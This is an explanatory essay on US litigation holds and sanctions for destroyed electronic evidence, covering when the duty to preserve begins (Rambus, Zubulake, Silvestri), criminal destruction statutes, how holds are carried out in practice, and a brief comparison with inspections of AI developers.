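# Litigation Holds and Sanctions for Destroyed Electronic Evidence, and What They Suggest for AI Inspections

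## What litigation holds and spoliation are

A litigation hold is the set of instructions and technical steps an organisation uses to stop deleting records that may matter in a lawsuit. Spoliation is destroying, altering or failing to keep evidence that one had a duty to preserve. Both are terms in US civil procedure, the rules for non-criminal lawsuits between private parties, companies and public bodies. A court that finds spoliation can order the party responsible to pay costs, tell the jury it may assume the missing material was unfavourable to that party or, in extreme cases, decide the lawsuit for the other side. These powers matter so much in the United States because each side there builds its case largely from records its opponent holds.

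Each side obtains those records during a stage called discovery. Under the older federal practice, the parties learned about each other's case mainly from the pleadings, the formal papers that set out claims and defences. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), described such trials as "carried on in the dark". After a tug sank and five of its crew drowned, the owners' lawyer interviewed the survivors and kept their signed statements. The representative of one of the dead men later sued and asked for copies. The survivors had already testified at a public hearing, and the Court let the lawyer keep his files. But it also stated a broad general principle that each side can force the other to hand over the relevant facts it holds.

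In practice, a company that receives a request for documents searches its own email, files and databases, and its own lawyers decide which documents the request covers. For example, an employee who believes her manager passed her over because of her age needs the manager's messages to prove it, but her employer has them, and she sees only what it sends back.

Without a penalty for destruction, discovery would favour a party that destroys a damaging record early over an honest one that hands it over and loses the case. The employee cannot ask for a message that she has no reason to suspect exists. If she does learn that it is missing, she must argue that a message nobody can now read was important. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, treats this difficulty as potentially decisive, because the side that has to prove the harm may lose for lack of proof.

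### The vocabulary, in one accident

Suppose a shopper slips on a wet supermarket floor and breaks a wrist, and a camera above the aisle records the fall. The footage is electronically stored information, or ESI, which GW Law's *Glossary of Common E-Discovery Terms* defines as information in electronic form, whatever the medium. The store manager, who has emails about a leaking freezer, is a custodian. *What Is a Custodian in eDiscovery?* (Venio Systems, 2026) defines a custodian as a person, or occasionally a system, with possession, custody or control of relevant ESI. The camera system overwrites its footage after thirty days, a period called its retention window.

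A week after the fall, the shopper's lawyer writes that a claim is coming. The store's lawyer then issues a litigation hold, which tells the manager to keep the emails and the security office to copy the footage and switch off the overwriting. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), guidance from a US legal research institute, prefers the term "legal hold" because an organisation may need to take the same steps for a tax audit or a government investigation. If the store does nothing and the system overwrites the footage on day thirty, the loss is spoliation, even though no one deleted the footage manually. At trial, the judge might then tell the jurors that they may draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the footage would have hurt the store.

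*Rule 37(e)* recounts a March 2015 ruling by a federal court in Nevada on nearly these facts, in a case against Smith's Food & Drug Centers. The company knew ten days after a customer's fall that she had hired a lawyer, but it still lost the video. It argued that this is not a perfect world and that employees do not always follow policies. The judge called that "a cavalier disregard of its legal preservation duties" and gave the jury an adverse inference instruction. The customer might not get that instruction today, because since December 2015 Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has allowed adverse inferences over lost electronically stored information only when a party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

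### Why deletion is lawful until a duty begins

No general rule of US law requires a business to keep its records forever. If the shopper had gone home unhurt, the supermarket could have let its cameras overwrite the day's footage without facing sanctions later. The committee that drafted Rule 37(e) wrote that the rule "does not apply when information is lost before a duty to preserve ..." (quoted in *Rule 37(e)*). Courts follow this limit, as when a federal court in Kansas refused in 2016 to sanction Marten Transport, a trucking company, because its duty to preserve the data arose only after the data was lost.

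The main reason is cost. Companies produce many records, and most will never matter to a lawsuit. Even after a company recognises the threat of a lawsuit, it need not keep every email and backup tape. A New York federal court held in 2003, in an employee's discrimination suit against the bank UBS Warburg, that such a rule would "cripple large corporations", and the Sedona Conference reports that other courts agree. The company must take reasonable, but not perfect, steps to preserve what is relevant to the dispute and proportionate to its size.

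Before the lawyer's letter arrives, the supermarket's thirty-day overwriting is routine. The deletion software keeps running in the same way once the duty begins, so the store has to interrupt it, and the legal question is whether it did so in time and with reasonable care. The date the duty begins is therefore important. Until then, a company is free to choose a short retention window, and one that expects to be sued sooner or later has an obvious reason to do so.

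### From a jewel to a chat message

The Sedona Conference traces the doctrine of spoliation to *Armory v Delamirie*, which the Court of King's Bench in England decided in July 1722. A chimney sweeper's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it, and the goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence. The boy refused and demanded the jewel back, but the apprentice returned only the empty socket, so the boy sued.

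He had a good claim but no way to prove what the stones were worth, because the goldsmith had them. According to the case report, reprinted in Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*, members of the trade testified to the value of a jewel of the finest quality that would fit the socket. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the stones and showed them to be worse than that, it should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best. The Sedona Conference's summary says the jeweller lost the jewel, which is not quite what happened. He was withholding the stones and could have escaped the presumption by bringing them to court, an option that a party that has destroyed a record doesn't have.

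Lawyers connect the case with the Latin maxim *omnia praesumuntur contra spoliatorem*, which Adams (2012), in *Reconsidering Spoliation Doctrine Through the Lens of Tort Law*, translates as "all things are presumed against a wrongdoer". Adams finds two justifications for the doctrine. The first is consciousness of guilt. People who destroy evidence usually do so because it incriminates them, so the destruction is a clue to what the evidence showed. The second is fairness of process. The destruction leaves the opponent and the court with less evidence, whatever the motive.

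The two justifications are compatible when someone shreds a file on purpose, but they can lead to different results when the loss is careless. If a supermarket forgets to save its footage, the mistake is no evidence of what the footage showed, so a jury can't rely on consciousness of guilt to infer that it was damaging. But the injured shopper is as badly off as if the store had destroyed it on purpose, so fairness still supports some remedy for her. Judges have also disagreed for two centuries about how much deliberate destruction should count against the person responsible. Adams contrasts a Supreme Court decision of 1817, which held that throwing a ship's papers overboard before capture justified suspicion but took away none of the owner's rights, with a Missouri decision of 1882, which let a presumption replace the lost proof.

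Courts were dealing with the careless loss of records well before computers. Maguire and Vincent, in *Admissions Implied from Spoliation or Related Conduct* (1935), describe a dispute over Missouri laws of 1905 and 1907 that capped railway freight rates. The railways challenged the caps, kept charging more while the suits were pending, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1913. When shippers sought refunds, at least some of the railways had already discarded the shipping records in routine clear-outs. One carrier's witness testified that keeping all its station records for the period would have taken more than eleven miles of shelving. The court-appointed official who heard the claims found negligence but not fraud, because the railways had known that they might owe refunds and had not ordered their staff to keep the papers. He applied the maxim and shifted to the railways the burden of showing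 that no refund was due. In April 1933 a federal judge overruled him, holding that the doctrine requires fraud and stressing that the shippers had once had their own copies. Maguire and Vincent looked for a decision that clearly drew an implied admission from carelessness alone and found none.

Railways cleared paper files by the mile, so Adams slightly oversimplifies in saying that paper stayed in one place unless someone actively destroyed it. But someone had to decide that the shelves were full, and a clerk had to carry the files out. Email and chat removed both steps. Staff now create enormous numbers of records, often without thinking of them as records, and businesses commonly run systems that delete them automatically after a fairly short time. The best-known example is Google's automatic deletion of staff chats, which three courts later examined. A party that carries on as usual will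 therefore lose evidence. An honest litigant could once meet the duty to preserve mostly by leaving things alone, but the duty now requires someone to act.

The duty may also start earlier than it used to. Keeling (2018), in *Sometimes, Old Rules Know Best*, argues that at common law a defendant had to preserve evidence only once a suit had been filed or the defendant knew that one was coming soon, whereas courts now ask whether litigation was reasonably foreseeable. Keeling wants the older rule back because companies have to store immense amounts of data for suits that no one has yet brought. Adams reports the same expense but blames uncertainty, saying that companies keep far too much, at "staggering financial costs", because they cannot tell which conduct will bring sanctions. Almost any clear rule would help with the problem Adams describes, but Keeling's objection would remain unless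 the duty started later.

### Three sources of a duty to keep records

In most disputes, the duty to keep records comes from the common law, a court order, or a statute or regulation. Paul Grimm, a federal judge in Maryland, also listed ethical rules, contracts and other special circumstances in a 2010 opinion that the National Law Review quotes.

Judges developed the common-law duty to preserve evidence case by case. It arises without any order or request, when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, and applies only to that dispute. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure do not define it. Grimm (2015), in *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure*, notes that Rule 37(e) creates no duty to preserve ESI and leaves the common-law duty in place; the rule governs what a court may do after a party breaches that duty. The party therefore has to decide when the duty has begun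 and which records it covers, often with only a rough idea of what its opponent will allege, and a judge reviews those decisions afterwards.

In a preservation order, a judge names records that a party must keep, which removes much of the guesswork. The order normally requires an existing lawsuit and a judge who has heard the parties, so it tends to come later than the common-law duty. Since 2015 the federal rules have expressly allowed judges to address ESI preservation in the order that sets a case's timetable, and the drafting committee expected that preservation orders "may become more common". Disobeying a preservation order carries its own penalties. Adams lists those available under Rule 37(b) against a party that defies a discovery order: the judge may treat disputed facts as proved, strike out the party's claims or defences, enter judgment against it or hold it in contempt.

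A standing duty to keep records applies all the time, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. For example, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, requires brokers and dealers to retain their communications. A standing duty is much easier to apply than the common-law one because no one has to establish when someone first expected a lawsuit.

An opponent in a lawsuit cannot necessarily take advantage of the breach. In the UBS Warburg litigation, the court held that the employee was not one of the people Rule 17a-4 was meant to benefit. In 2017 a federal appeals court considered the case of JetStream Ground Services, an employer that had disposed of employment records a federal regulation required it to keep. According to the Sedona Conference's summary, the breach did not oblige the trial court to give an adverse inference instruction, because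 there was no finding of intent to deprive the opponent of the records and other testimony made up for the loss.

Breaching a standing duty can still strengthen a case for sanctions, and *Rule 37(e)* describes two ways. If a company knew of the duty and usually complied with it, a sudden lapse starts to look deliberate. If the regulation exists to protect people like the plaintiff, a court may conclude that the company should have foreseen a suit from someone like that, in which case the common-law duty would apply too.

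### Challenge inspections

Arms control has a procedure that puts a suspected party in much the same position as a defendant in discovery. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member state can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another, on a timetable of hours and days. The suspected state, or a company on its territory, holds the logs, stock records and messages that inspectors would want to read, and it learns of the demand before they arrive. Honest operators need that warning to arrange escorts and make the site safe, but a dishonest one can use it to wipe a server, and one that does nothing may still lose records if its systems delete them on schedule. The same would hold for an AI developer facing an international inspection, since most of the evidence about what it had trained and run would be electronic and in its own hands. In a US lawsuit, such a warning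 starts a legal duty to stop deleting records, and a judge can punish a party that ignores it. An inspection request would need its own rule and tribunal to have the same effect.

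## When the duty to preserve begins

A party must start preserving evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be months or years before anyone files a complaint. Judge Linn (2011), in *Micron Technology, Inc. v. Rambus Inc.*, applied an objective test of whether a reasonable party in the same circumstances would have foreseen the suit, so a company can breach the duty without ever having thought about a lawsuit. Linn added that the mere existence of a potential claim or a distant possibility of litigation does not trigger the duty. Otherwise, a large company could never delete anything, because somebody might sue it on any given day.

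The party must also have had reason to see that the records would matter. In its 2015 note to *Rule 37(e)*, the drafting committee told judges to consider how much warning a party had that a lawsuit was probable and that the lost records would bear on it. *A Party Is Not Required to Preserve All Its Documents* (2015) describes an appeal on this point. The appeals court agreed with the defendants that both lower-court judges had applied the wrong standard, because neither had decided whether the company accused of losing evidence knew, or should have known, that the evidence could be relevant.

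Judges are meant to answer both questions from what the party knew at the time. The committee noted that early warnings often give only limited information about the eventual lawsuit, and it warned judges against using hindsight. Under the Sedona Conference's guidelines on legal holds, an organisation's decision is likewise judged by whether it was reasonable and in good faith when it was made. *Finding No Duty To Preserve, Court Denies Motion for Sanctions* summarises a case in which the court added that litigation may become probable at a different time from when a party should have anticipated it.

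### A plaintiff who did not own the evidence

Plaintiffs also have a duty to preserve evidence, and theirs often begins first because they usually think about suing before the defendant hears of a claim. In November 1994, Mark Silvestri crashed his landlady's Chevrolet into a utility pole. The airbag did not open, and he suffered disfiguring facial injuries. While he was in hospital, his parents hired a lawyer, who brought in two accident investigators. One inspected the car about a week after the crash and told the lawyer that "General Motors needs to see the car".

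The car stayed unrepaired for two or three months, until the owner signed it over to his insurer, which sold it to a firm that repaired and resold it. Nobody told General Motors about the accident until Silvestri sued, almost three years after it happened. The company eventually found the car in Quebec.

In *Silvestri v. General Motors Corp*, Judge Niemeyer (2001) held that the duty to preserve evidence begins before a suit, once a party reasonably should know that the evidence may be relevant to anticipated litigation. He rejected as too narrow Silvestri's argument that he had no duty to preserve a car he did not own. Someone who cannot preserve evidence because it belongs to another person must still tell the opponent how to get access to it, or that it may soon be gone. Silvestri's lawyer and investigators had recognised within weeks that he would be suing General Motors and that the company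 ought to inspect the car, so there was little doubt that the duty had begun by then. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of his whole case. One of the three judges, Traxler, agreed about the duty but thought dismissal excessive, because General Motors' own expert had testified that he had enough information to form his opinions.

### The usual triggers

Formal service of a complaint is the clearest trigger for the duty to preserve. Sidley's *Sines v. Kessler* (2021), a law firm's summary of a ruling in the suit over the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, reports that one defendant's duty arose "at the latest" when he received the summons. A party that waits for a summons before it stops deleting evidence may therefore already be late.

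In a preservation letter, a prospective opponent announces a claim and asks the recipient to keep certain records. OpenAI received one in January 2024. The letter makes it very hard for the recipient to deny knowing about the claim by that date, though it does not create the duty to preserve. Linn cites an earlier suit against Motel 6, in which the appeals court held that the company had no reason to suspect litigation until, at the earliest, the plaintiff's lawyer sent a demand letter. The alleged spoliation happened before then, so the company had not breached any duty.

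A letter about a possible legal claim may be too vague to start the duty to preserve evidence. In 2007 a federal court in Colorado held that a letter to Land O'Lakes, an agricultural cooperative, did not start the duty. A small feed company's lawyer had written to complain about a possible trademark infringement, but had not threatened to sue or asked Land O'Lakes to keep anything, and had suggested that the two companies might settle the matter between themselves. A lawyer who avoids threats to keep negotiations friendly therefore risks delaying the other side's duty to preserve evidence.

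A regulator's inquiry is a strong sign that a private suit is likely when the inquiry is a step towards that suit. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader at UBS Warburg, filed a discrimination charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on 16 August 2001. An employee generally has to file such a charge before suing under the federal employment discrimination laws, so the bank could tell who was likely to sue and over what. Judge Scheindlin (2003) held in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* that the duty to preserve evidence arose no later than the day she filed. A company learns much less about future private suits from an inquiry into its whole industry.

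It is harder to tell whether an accident alone triggers the duty to preserve, because many injured people never sue. In the cases above, there were other signs of a possible lawsuit. Smith's, the Nevada supermarket company, knew that its customer had hired a lawyer, and an investigator had told Silvestri's lawyer that his client had a case.

Internal talk about a dispute is harder still to judge, because staff speculate about many things. In April 2001, four months before Zubulake filed her charge, colleagues began labelling emails about her as privileged communications with a lawyer, presumably to keep them out of a lawsuit. They had not copied in a lawyer and were not discussing legal matters. In one of the emails, a co-worker in effect called for her dismissal. Her supervisor later testified that the possibility of a suit was "in the back of my head". Scheindlin wrote that one or two employees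 who think a colleague might sue do not generally impose a duty on the whole firm. But almost everyone who dealt with Zubulake seemed to have recognised the possibility, and the false labels helped to prove it, so Scheindlin put the start of the duty in April.

A party's own plan to sue can be the trigger least visible to outsiders, who may learn of it only through discovery. Under the Sedona Conference's guidelines, an organisation anticipates litigation when it has notice of a "credible probability" that it will become involved in a suit, seriously contemplates starting one, or takes specific steps to do so. A prospective plaintiff controls much of the timing of these steps and can arrange to destroy its records first. Courts faced this problem in the Rambus litigation.

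### Rambus and the two dates

Rambus licensed memory-chip technology to manufacturers and made no chips itself. In the late 1990s it was promoting a design called RDRAM, but it also believed that its inventions covered SDRAM, a competing type of memory that some of its licensees were making. Suing them too early would have antagonised the partners it needed for RDRAM. In January 1998 its chief executive told Joel Karp, the vice-president for intellectual property, to draw up a strategy for licensing and litigation. An outside lawyer told Karp that the royalties he had in mind would lead to a lawsuit instead of a licensing programme, and advised Rambus to adopt a document-retention policy as part of getting "battle ready".

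Karp presented the policy to staff that July, with slides titled "BEFORE LITIGATION: A Document Retention/Destruction Policy". The policy allowed staff to keep destroying relevant evidence until litigation began. In the same month, Rambus erased all but one of its 1,269 email backup tapes, keeping the one that helped it establish the date of an invention. It held its first "shred day" in September 1998. On 26 August 1999 it held a second, destroying 300 boxes of documents that weighed between 9,000 and 18,000 pounds. Rambus had listed this "shredding party" among its quarterly goals for licensing and litigation readiness, and its lawyers had already prepared a timetable for filing suit on 1 October. It issued a litigation hold in December 1999 and sued Hitachi the following month.

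In August 2000 two other manufacturers, Micron and Hynix, sued Rambus in different courts to challenge its patents, and each argued that Rambus had destroyed evidence. On virtually the same facts, the trial judges disagreed about when litigation became foreseeable. In California, Judge Whyte ruled in 2006 that Rambus had not reasonably foreseen litigation until late 1999, because several things still had to happen before it would sue. For example, the relevant patents had to issue, and a manufacturer had to reject its licensing terms. Whyte called the destruction "a permissible business decision", and Rambus went on to win a $349 million judgment against Hynix. In Delaware, Judge Robinson ruled in 2009 that litigation was foreseeable by December 1998, when Karp had set out a time frame and a motive for suing. The second shred day came after that date, and Robinson held all twelve patents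 in the case unenforceable against Micron.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, decided both appeals on 13 May 2011. Rambus asked it to require that litigation be imminent, or at least probable without significant contingencies. Linn refused, reasoning that it would make little sense to let a party destroy evidence until it had cleared the last hurdle to a lawsuit, when it had expected to clear them all from the start. Linn (2011), in *Hynix Semiconductor Inc. v. Rambus Inc*, found that Whyte had considered only whether contingencies existed, not how likely they were to be resolved. Rambus had deliberately broadened its patent claims to cover chips that met the industry standard, and it planned to ask for a royalty that its own lawyers expected to end in a lawsuit. Whyte had also relied on the fact that Rambus had no board approval or budget for litigation in the summer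 of 1999, but Linn found nothing in the record to show that either had changed by the time Rambus sued Hitachi.

Linn gave particular weight to the fact that Rambus, as the patent holder, largely controlled whether there would be a lawsuit and so could foresee one sooner than the manufacturers could. A long and untroubled business relationship usually makes a suit less foreseeable, but here the RDRAM partnership had only delayed litigation. A company that has long destroyed documents on a regular schedule for general business reasons is relatively unlikely to commit spoliation by continuing to do so. Rambus, however, had adopted its retention policy as part of a litigation strategy, and Linn treated that as evidence that it foresaw litigation.

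Linn also drew on the rule that protects lawyers' working papers, which was at issue in *Hickman v. Taylor*. A party can claim that protection for documents it prepared for possible litigation, even if the litigation is not imminent. It would be odd to let a company withhold papers because it foresaw a lawsuit but not require it to keep them.

The appeals court upheld the finding of spoliation in Micron's case but sent the sanction back to Robinson, who had not adequately explained the finding of bad faith. In January 2013 the District of Delaware again held the patents unenforceable against Micron. In Hynix's case the appeals court set aside the $349 million judgment. Whyte (2012), in *Hynix Semiconductor Inc. v. Rambus Inc*, went further than the appeals court required and now found that Rambus should have foreseen litigation even before the first shred day in September 1998. He accepted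 that most of the paper shredded on the second shred day was printouts of circuit designs and that many damaging documents had survived. But Rambus had kept no list of what it destroyed, so nobody could establish what else had been lost. *Case Update* (2013) reports that the eventual sanction was a $250 million credit against the judgment, which reduced it by more than two thirds.

Linn noted that Whyte's court was the only one to find that the duty to preserve began after the second shred day. A federal court in Virginia had also considered the shredding, in a suit between Rambus and another manufacturer, Infineon. NOAA's *Litigation Holds Whitepaper*, guidance from the US oceans and weather agency, quotes that court's 2004 ruling that a party must suspend routine purging once it reasonably anticipates litigation.

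### Breaking another record-keeping rule

Sometimes a company loses records that a regulation, an order in another case or its own retention policy required it to keep. The 2015 committee note to *Rule 37(e)* warns judges that such requirements may serve purposes unrelated to the current lawsuit. Breaking one does not necessarily mean the company had a duty to preserve the records for that lawsuit, and does not by itself prove that its efforts to preserve them were unreasonable.

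In the UBS case, the bank had different policies in different places. One required it to keep monthly backup tapes for three years, and it lost several of them sooner. In Hong Kong, where the human resources employee responsible for Zubulake worked, the policy required only one month. Scheindlin held that the dispute required UBS to keep the Hong Kong tapes even after its policy allowed it to recycle them, and found the bank grossly negligent, if not reckless, for losing them.

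The judge in the Smith's supermarket case likewise said that failing to follow internal policies is not in itself spoliation. Otherwise a company that sometimes fell short of its own generous retention policy would be worse off than one that had no policy.

The *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* suggests that the breach can still be evidence that the company should have foreseen the suit or lost the records deliberately.

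### When destruction is a crime

Criminal statutes depend much more on what the person destroying the evidence intended. California makes it a misdemeanour to destroy a document wilfully, knowing that it is "about to be produced in evidence", to prevent its production. This provision mattered in Micron's case because Rambus's confidential communications with its lawyers could lose their protection if Rambus had likely committed a crime. Rambus argued that it had shredded its documents too long before suing to violate the statute. It cited a case in which a California court held that a murderer had not violated the statute by burning his clothes before the police began to investigate. Linn distinguished that case because the murderer had no control over when an investigation would start, whereas Rambus controlled the timing of both the destruction and the lawsuit. The communications stayed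 in evidence and helped to prove spoliation.

The best-known federal prosecution was of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. In October 2001, as Enron's accounting scandal unfolded, Andersen managers urged staff to follow the firm's document-retention policy, and employees shredded large quantities of paper. Prosecutors used a statute against knowingly and "corruptly" persuading someone to destroy documents to keep them from an official proceeding. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had not required jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong, or that it had any particular proceeding in mind. The proceeding did not have to be underway, but the person urging the destruction had to foresee it. In a passage that Linn quotes, the Court also observed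 that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government.

Congress had already passed a broader statute in 2002, in response to Enron. Section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code punishes anyone who knowingly destroys a record with intent to impede a federal investigation or the proper administration of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is twenty years in prison. It also covers destruction "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter, so a person can commit the offence before any investigation or proceeding begins.

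Section 1519 can apply before the civil duty to preserve begins, because it depends on the person's own purpose, even if a reasonable party would not yet have foreseen a lawsuit. But it covers far fewer losses, since carelessness is not enough and a purely private dispute is not in itself a matter for a federal agency. A store that forgets to save its camera footage after an accident may breach the civil duty without violating section 1519.

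### Hindsight and early deletion

The main objection to the reasonable-anticipation test is that a company learns for certain when its duty began only when a judge picks a date, years later. The judge by then knows that the dispute ended in court, which the company had to guess. Whyte moved the date more than a year earlier on a largely unchanged record, partly because the appeals court had corrected the legal standard. He also cited additional evidence and said that, on rereading, the old evidence was stronger than he had thought. He called the erasure of the backup tapes in July 1998 "a close question".

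Appeals may not make the test more predictable. The start date is a finding of fact, which an appeals court normally overturns only for clear error. Two trial judges could therefore reach different dates, and both findings could stand. The Federal Circuit avoided that outcome by holding that Whyte had made a legal error. Judge Gajarsa, dissenting in part, objected that the majority had used its "flexible" standard to overturn Whyte's finding. The parties also disputed the start date in the cases about Google's deleted chats.

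Under this test, a party can also benefit from deleting evidence early. In March 1998 a Rambus email mentioned a "growing worry" that the backup tapes were "discoverable information". Rambus erased them that July, and Whyte decided that this was not spoliation because litigation was not yet reasonably foreseeable. He decided that shredding paper about six weeks later was spoliation.

A bright-line rule, such as Keeling's proposal to start the duty when a suit is filed or the defendant knows that one is coming soon, would give companies more certainty. But Rambus shows how a party could exploit a line drawn at filing. Its policy permitted destruction until litigation began, and Rambus would choose when to sue. It held its second shred day five weeks before the planned filing date. Linn objected that too narrow a standard gives free rein to the party with the most control over the documents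 and potentially the most to gain from destroying them. A defendant has less control over the filing date, but it could still shred its files as soon as it suspected a complaint was coming.

The Rambus evidence supports the reply more than the objection when a party is planning its own lawsuit. Uncertainty about when the duty begins burdens honest companies, but it also makes it risky for a dishonest one to wait until the last moment. A fixed trigger would be easier to defend if the party holding the records could neither choose nor predict the date, as may be true of an inspection request. Neither approach does much about a company that adopted a short retention window years earlier out of a general worry about lawsuits. Preserving those records would require a standing duty to keep them.

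## What a litigation hold requires in practice

Once the duty to preserve begins, a company has to find the relevant records and stop people and software from deleting them. Its lawyers usually direct this work but cannot do most of it themselves, because IT staff control the deletion settings and the employees involved in the dispute know where they keep their own notes and messages.

Suppose a company dismisses a sales manager, and her lawyer writes that she will sue for age discrimination. The company's in-house lawyer first works out what the parties will argue about, such as her performance, the reasons for dismissing her and the treatment of younger colleagues in the same job. The lawyer then uses those issues to identify the custodians, who here would include her supervisor, her close colleagues and the human resources officer who handled the dismissal. Other disputes can involve far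 more custodians. *Preservation Costs Survey Final Report* (Hubbard, 2014) uses records of past holds from several large US companies. At one of them, the median employment dispute placed eight people under a hold, while the median patent or product liability dispute placed more than 10,000.

The lawyer then asks the IT department which systems hold these people's records and how long each system keeps them. A written retention policy is a poor guide because practice often differs from it, and employees have habits that no policy describes. At UBS Warburg, a lawyer who relied on a diagram of the bank's systems would have missed the separate computer files that some staff kept about Laura Zubulake, and the relevant emails that others had printed and kept only on paper.

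Next, the lawyer sends each custodian a hold notice, which describes the dispute and the records to keep. Every company in Hubbard's survey issued such notices, but only 63 per cent tracked them. A notice can fail because the lawyer leaves someone out or tells people to keep "relevant" documents without explaining what is relevant. The notice also relies on the supervisor, whose own conduct is in question, to decide which of his messages to keep.

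A hold notice doesn't stop software from deleting data automatically, so the IT department must also suspend automatic deletion for the custodians' accounts and stop reusing any backup tapes the company has to keep. This step often fails because the lawyers and the IT staff don't talk to each other. Some chat systems also let each user decide whether to save messages. A company can either override that choice centrally or, as Google did, trust every custodian to make it correctly.

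Some records need copying at once, such as those on a laptop due for replacement or in a departing employee's account. General Electric told the committee drafting Rule 37(e) that about 35,000 of its employees leave or change jobs each year, according to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2014). Unless someone checks each departure against the list of current holds, the IT department may wipe a custodian's laptop and give it to a new employee.

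After that, the lawyer reminds custodians of the hold and checks that they are complying. The lawyer also records what the company did and when, because a judge may ask about it years later, when the people who set up the hold have left. Once the dispute is over, the lawyer releases the hold, and normal deletion resumes for any records that no other hold covers. Companies often hesitate to release a hold. One small company told Hubbard that after seven years of patent litigation "we dare not delete any records". An interviewee at a larger company complained that government investigators don't indicate whether or when an investigation has ended.

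### Counsel's duty to follow up

The best-known account of what lawyers must do after sending the notice is *Zubulake V* (2004), Judge Scheindlin's fifth written opinion in the UBS case. The bank's lawyers had told staff, orally and in writing, to keep relevant records. But they never warned one key employee and did not ask another to hand over files, according to Quimbee's *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC (Zubulake V)*, a case summary for law students. Employees deleted relevant emails, and some could not be recovered because backup tapes had been lost, as CCBJ's *Duty to Preserve Backup Tapes After Zubulake V* explains. Scheindlin decided to give the jury an adverse inference instruction about the deleted emails. She also ordered UBS to pay Zubulake's costs in seeking sanctions and the cost of any witness examinations that its late production of email made necessary.

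Scheindlin wrote that issuing a hold is "only the beginning" and that lawyers must take active steps to monitor compliance. They should reissue the notice periodically, so that new employees see it and others remember it. They should speak directly to the "key players", the people most likely to have relevant information, and remind them periodically too. They should also have employees hand over electronic copies of their relevant active files, and have the necessary backup tapes stored safely, apart from the rest. If there are only a few tapes, the lawyers might take possession of them.

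In a large case, lawyers may be unable to interview every key player. Scheindlin suggested that they could instead run a broad keyword search across the company's systems and keep a copy of every hit. They would not have to read the results yet, because the two sides could later agree on a narrower search for the documents to hand over.

Scheindlin also limited this duty. Lawyers need not watch a client "like a parent watching a child", and at some point the client becomes responsible for its own failures. UBS employees, for example, had deleted emails against explicit instructions, and she thought more diligent lawyers would have prevented only some of the damage. Reminders help with employees who forget or misunderstand, but if an employee wants a message to disappear, the company needs to have copied it before he reads the notice.

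*Zubulake V* is one trial judge's opinion, so other courts do not have to follow it, but many still do. Syfert's index of later decisions includes two from January 2025, both in a suit against New York City, that quote Scheindlin on monitoring compliance.

### Reasonable effort and records in other hands

Parties must take reasonable but not perfect steps to preserve evidence, and what counts as reasonable depends on the party. Judge Campbell, who chaired the committee that drafted Rule 37(e), explained in a 2014 memo, *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, that judges should consider a party's resources and sophistication. A multinational that is often in court should therefore do more than an individual who has never sued anyone. According to a summary of the committee's guidance published on the legal news site JD Supra, a party may also choose a cheaper way of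 preserving records if it is "substantially as effective" as a more expensive one. In the dismissed sales manager's case, copying eight mailboxes would probably be enough, and halting deletion for the whole workforce would be excessive.

The duty also depends on who holds the records. Under the federal rules, a party can demand documents in its opponent's "possession, custody, or control", and lawyers commonly use the same phrase to decide which records a hold covers. A company possesses the files on its own servers, and it generally controls its email at a cloud provider because its contract lets it retrieve the messages. But the provider will keep deleting messages on schedule until the company changes the settings or asks the provider to do so. In harder cases, some courts find control only if the party has a legal right to obtain the records, while others accept a practical ability to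 get them.

Employees' own phones are among the hardest cases. A supervisor may have discussed the dismissal by text message on his personal phone. Whether his employer controls those texts can depend on its policies, whether staff use their phones for work and whether it may demand access. A careful lawyer will at least ask the supervisor about his phone, tell him to turn off automatic deletion and offer to have the messages copied. The ruling against Mark Silvestri suggests that if the company cannot preserve something because another person holds it, the company should warn its opponent before the evidence disappears.

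A proposal published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, would have put this boundary into the rules. It would have required parties to make reasonable, good-faith efforts to preserve evidence in their possession, custody or control, but presumptively exempted some kinds of electronic data and excessive numbers of custodians. Campbell's committee considered detailed preservation rules of its own but concluded that no single set would suit the variety of cases in federal court. It also expected the problem to grow as people stored more information on remote servers.

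### How much a late hold loses

In *The New ESI Sanctions Framework Under the Proposed Rule 37(e) Amendments*, Favro (2015) criticises courts for focusing on whether and when a party suspended deletion rather than whether its efforts as a whole were reasonable. But when a system deletes records on a schedule, the timing of the hold determines which ones survive.

Suppose a chat system deletes each message W days after someone sends it. On the day of the trigger, day 0, the system still holds messages from day −W onwards. If the company suspends deletion D days later, the system will by then have deleted everything from before day D − W. Because of the delay, the company has therefore lost D days of messages, from day −W to day D − W.

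If a company deletes messages after 30 days and starts the hold 61 days after its duty to preserve began, it loses all 30 days of messages it had when the duty began and the first 31 days of messages written afterwards. Only messages from the last 30 days before the hold survive. By the time they wrote those messages, the people involved may have known about the claim for weeks and become more careful about what they wrote.

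With a retention window of one day, even a perfect hold issued at the moment of the trigger preserves only the previous day's data. The table shows the same calculation for several combinations, in days.

| Retention window (W) | Delay (D) | Past messages saved | Past messages lost | Later messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 61 | 0 | 30 | 31 |
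| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 1 | 60 |

A company loses one day of messages for each day it delays, whatever its retention window. A longer window gives it more time to act before it has lost everything from before the trigger, the period when the disputed events usually took place. A company with a one-day window has almost no time to save those messages, so its lawyers' speed mainly affects how many later messages it keeps.

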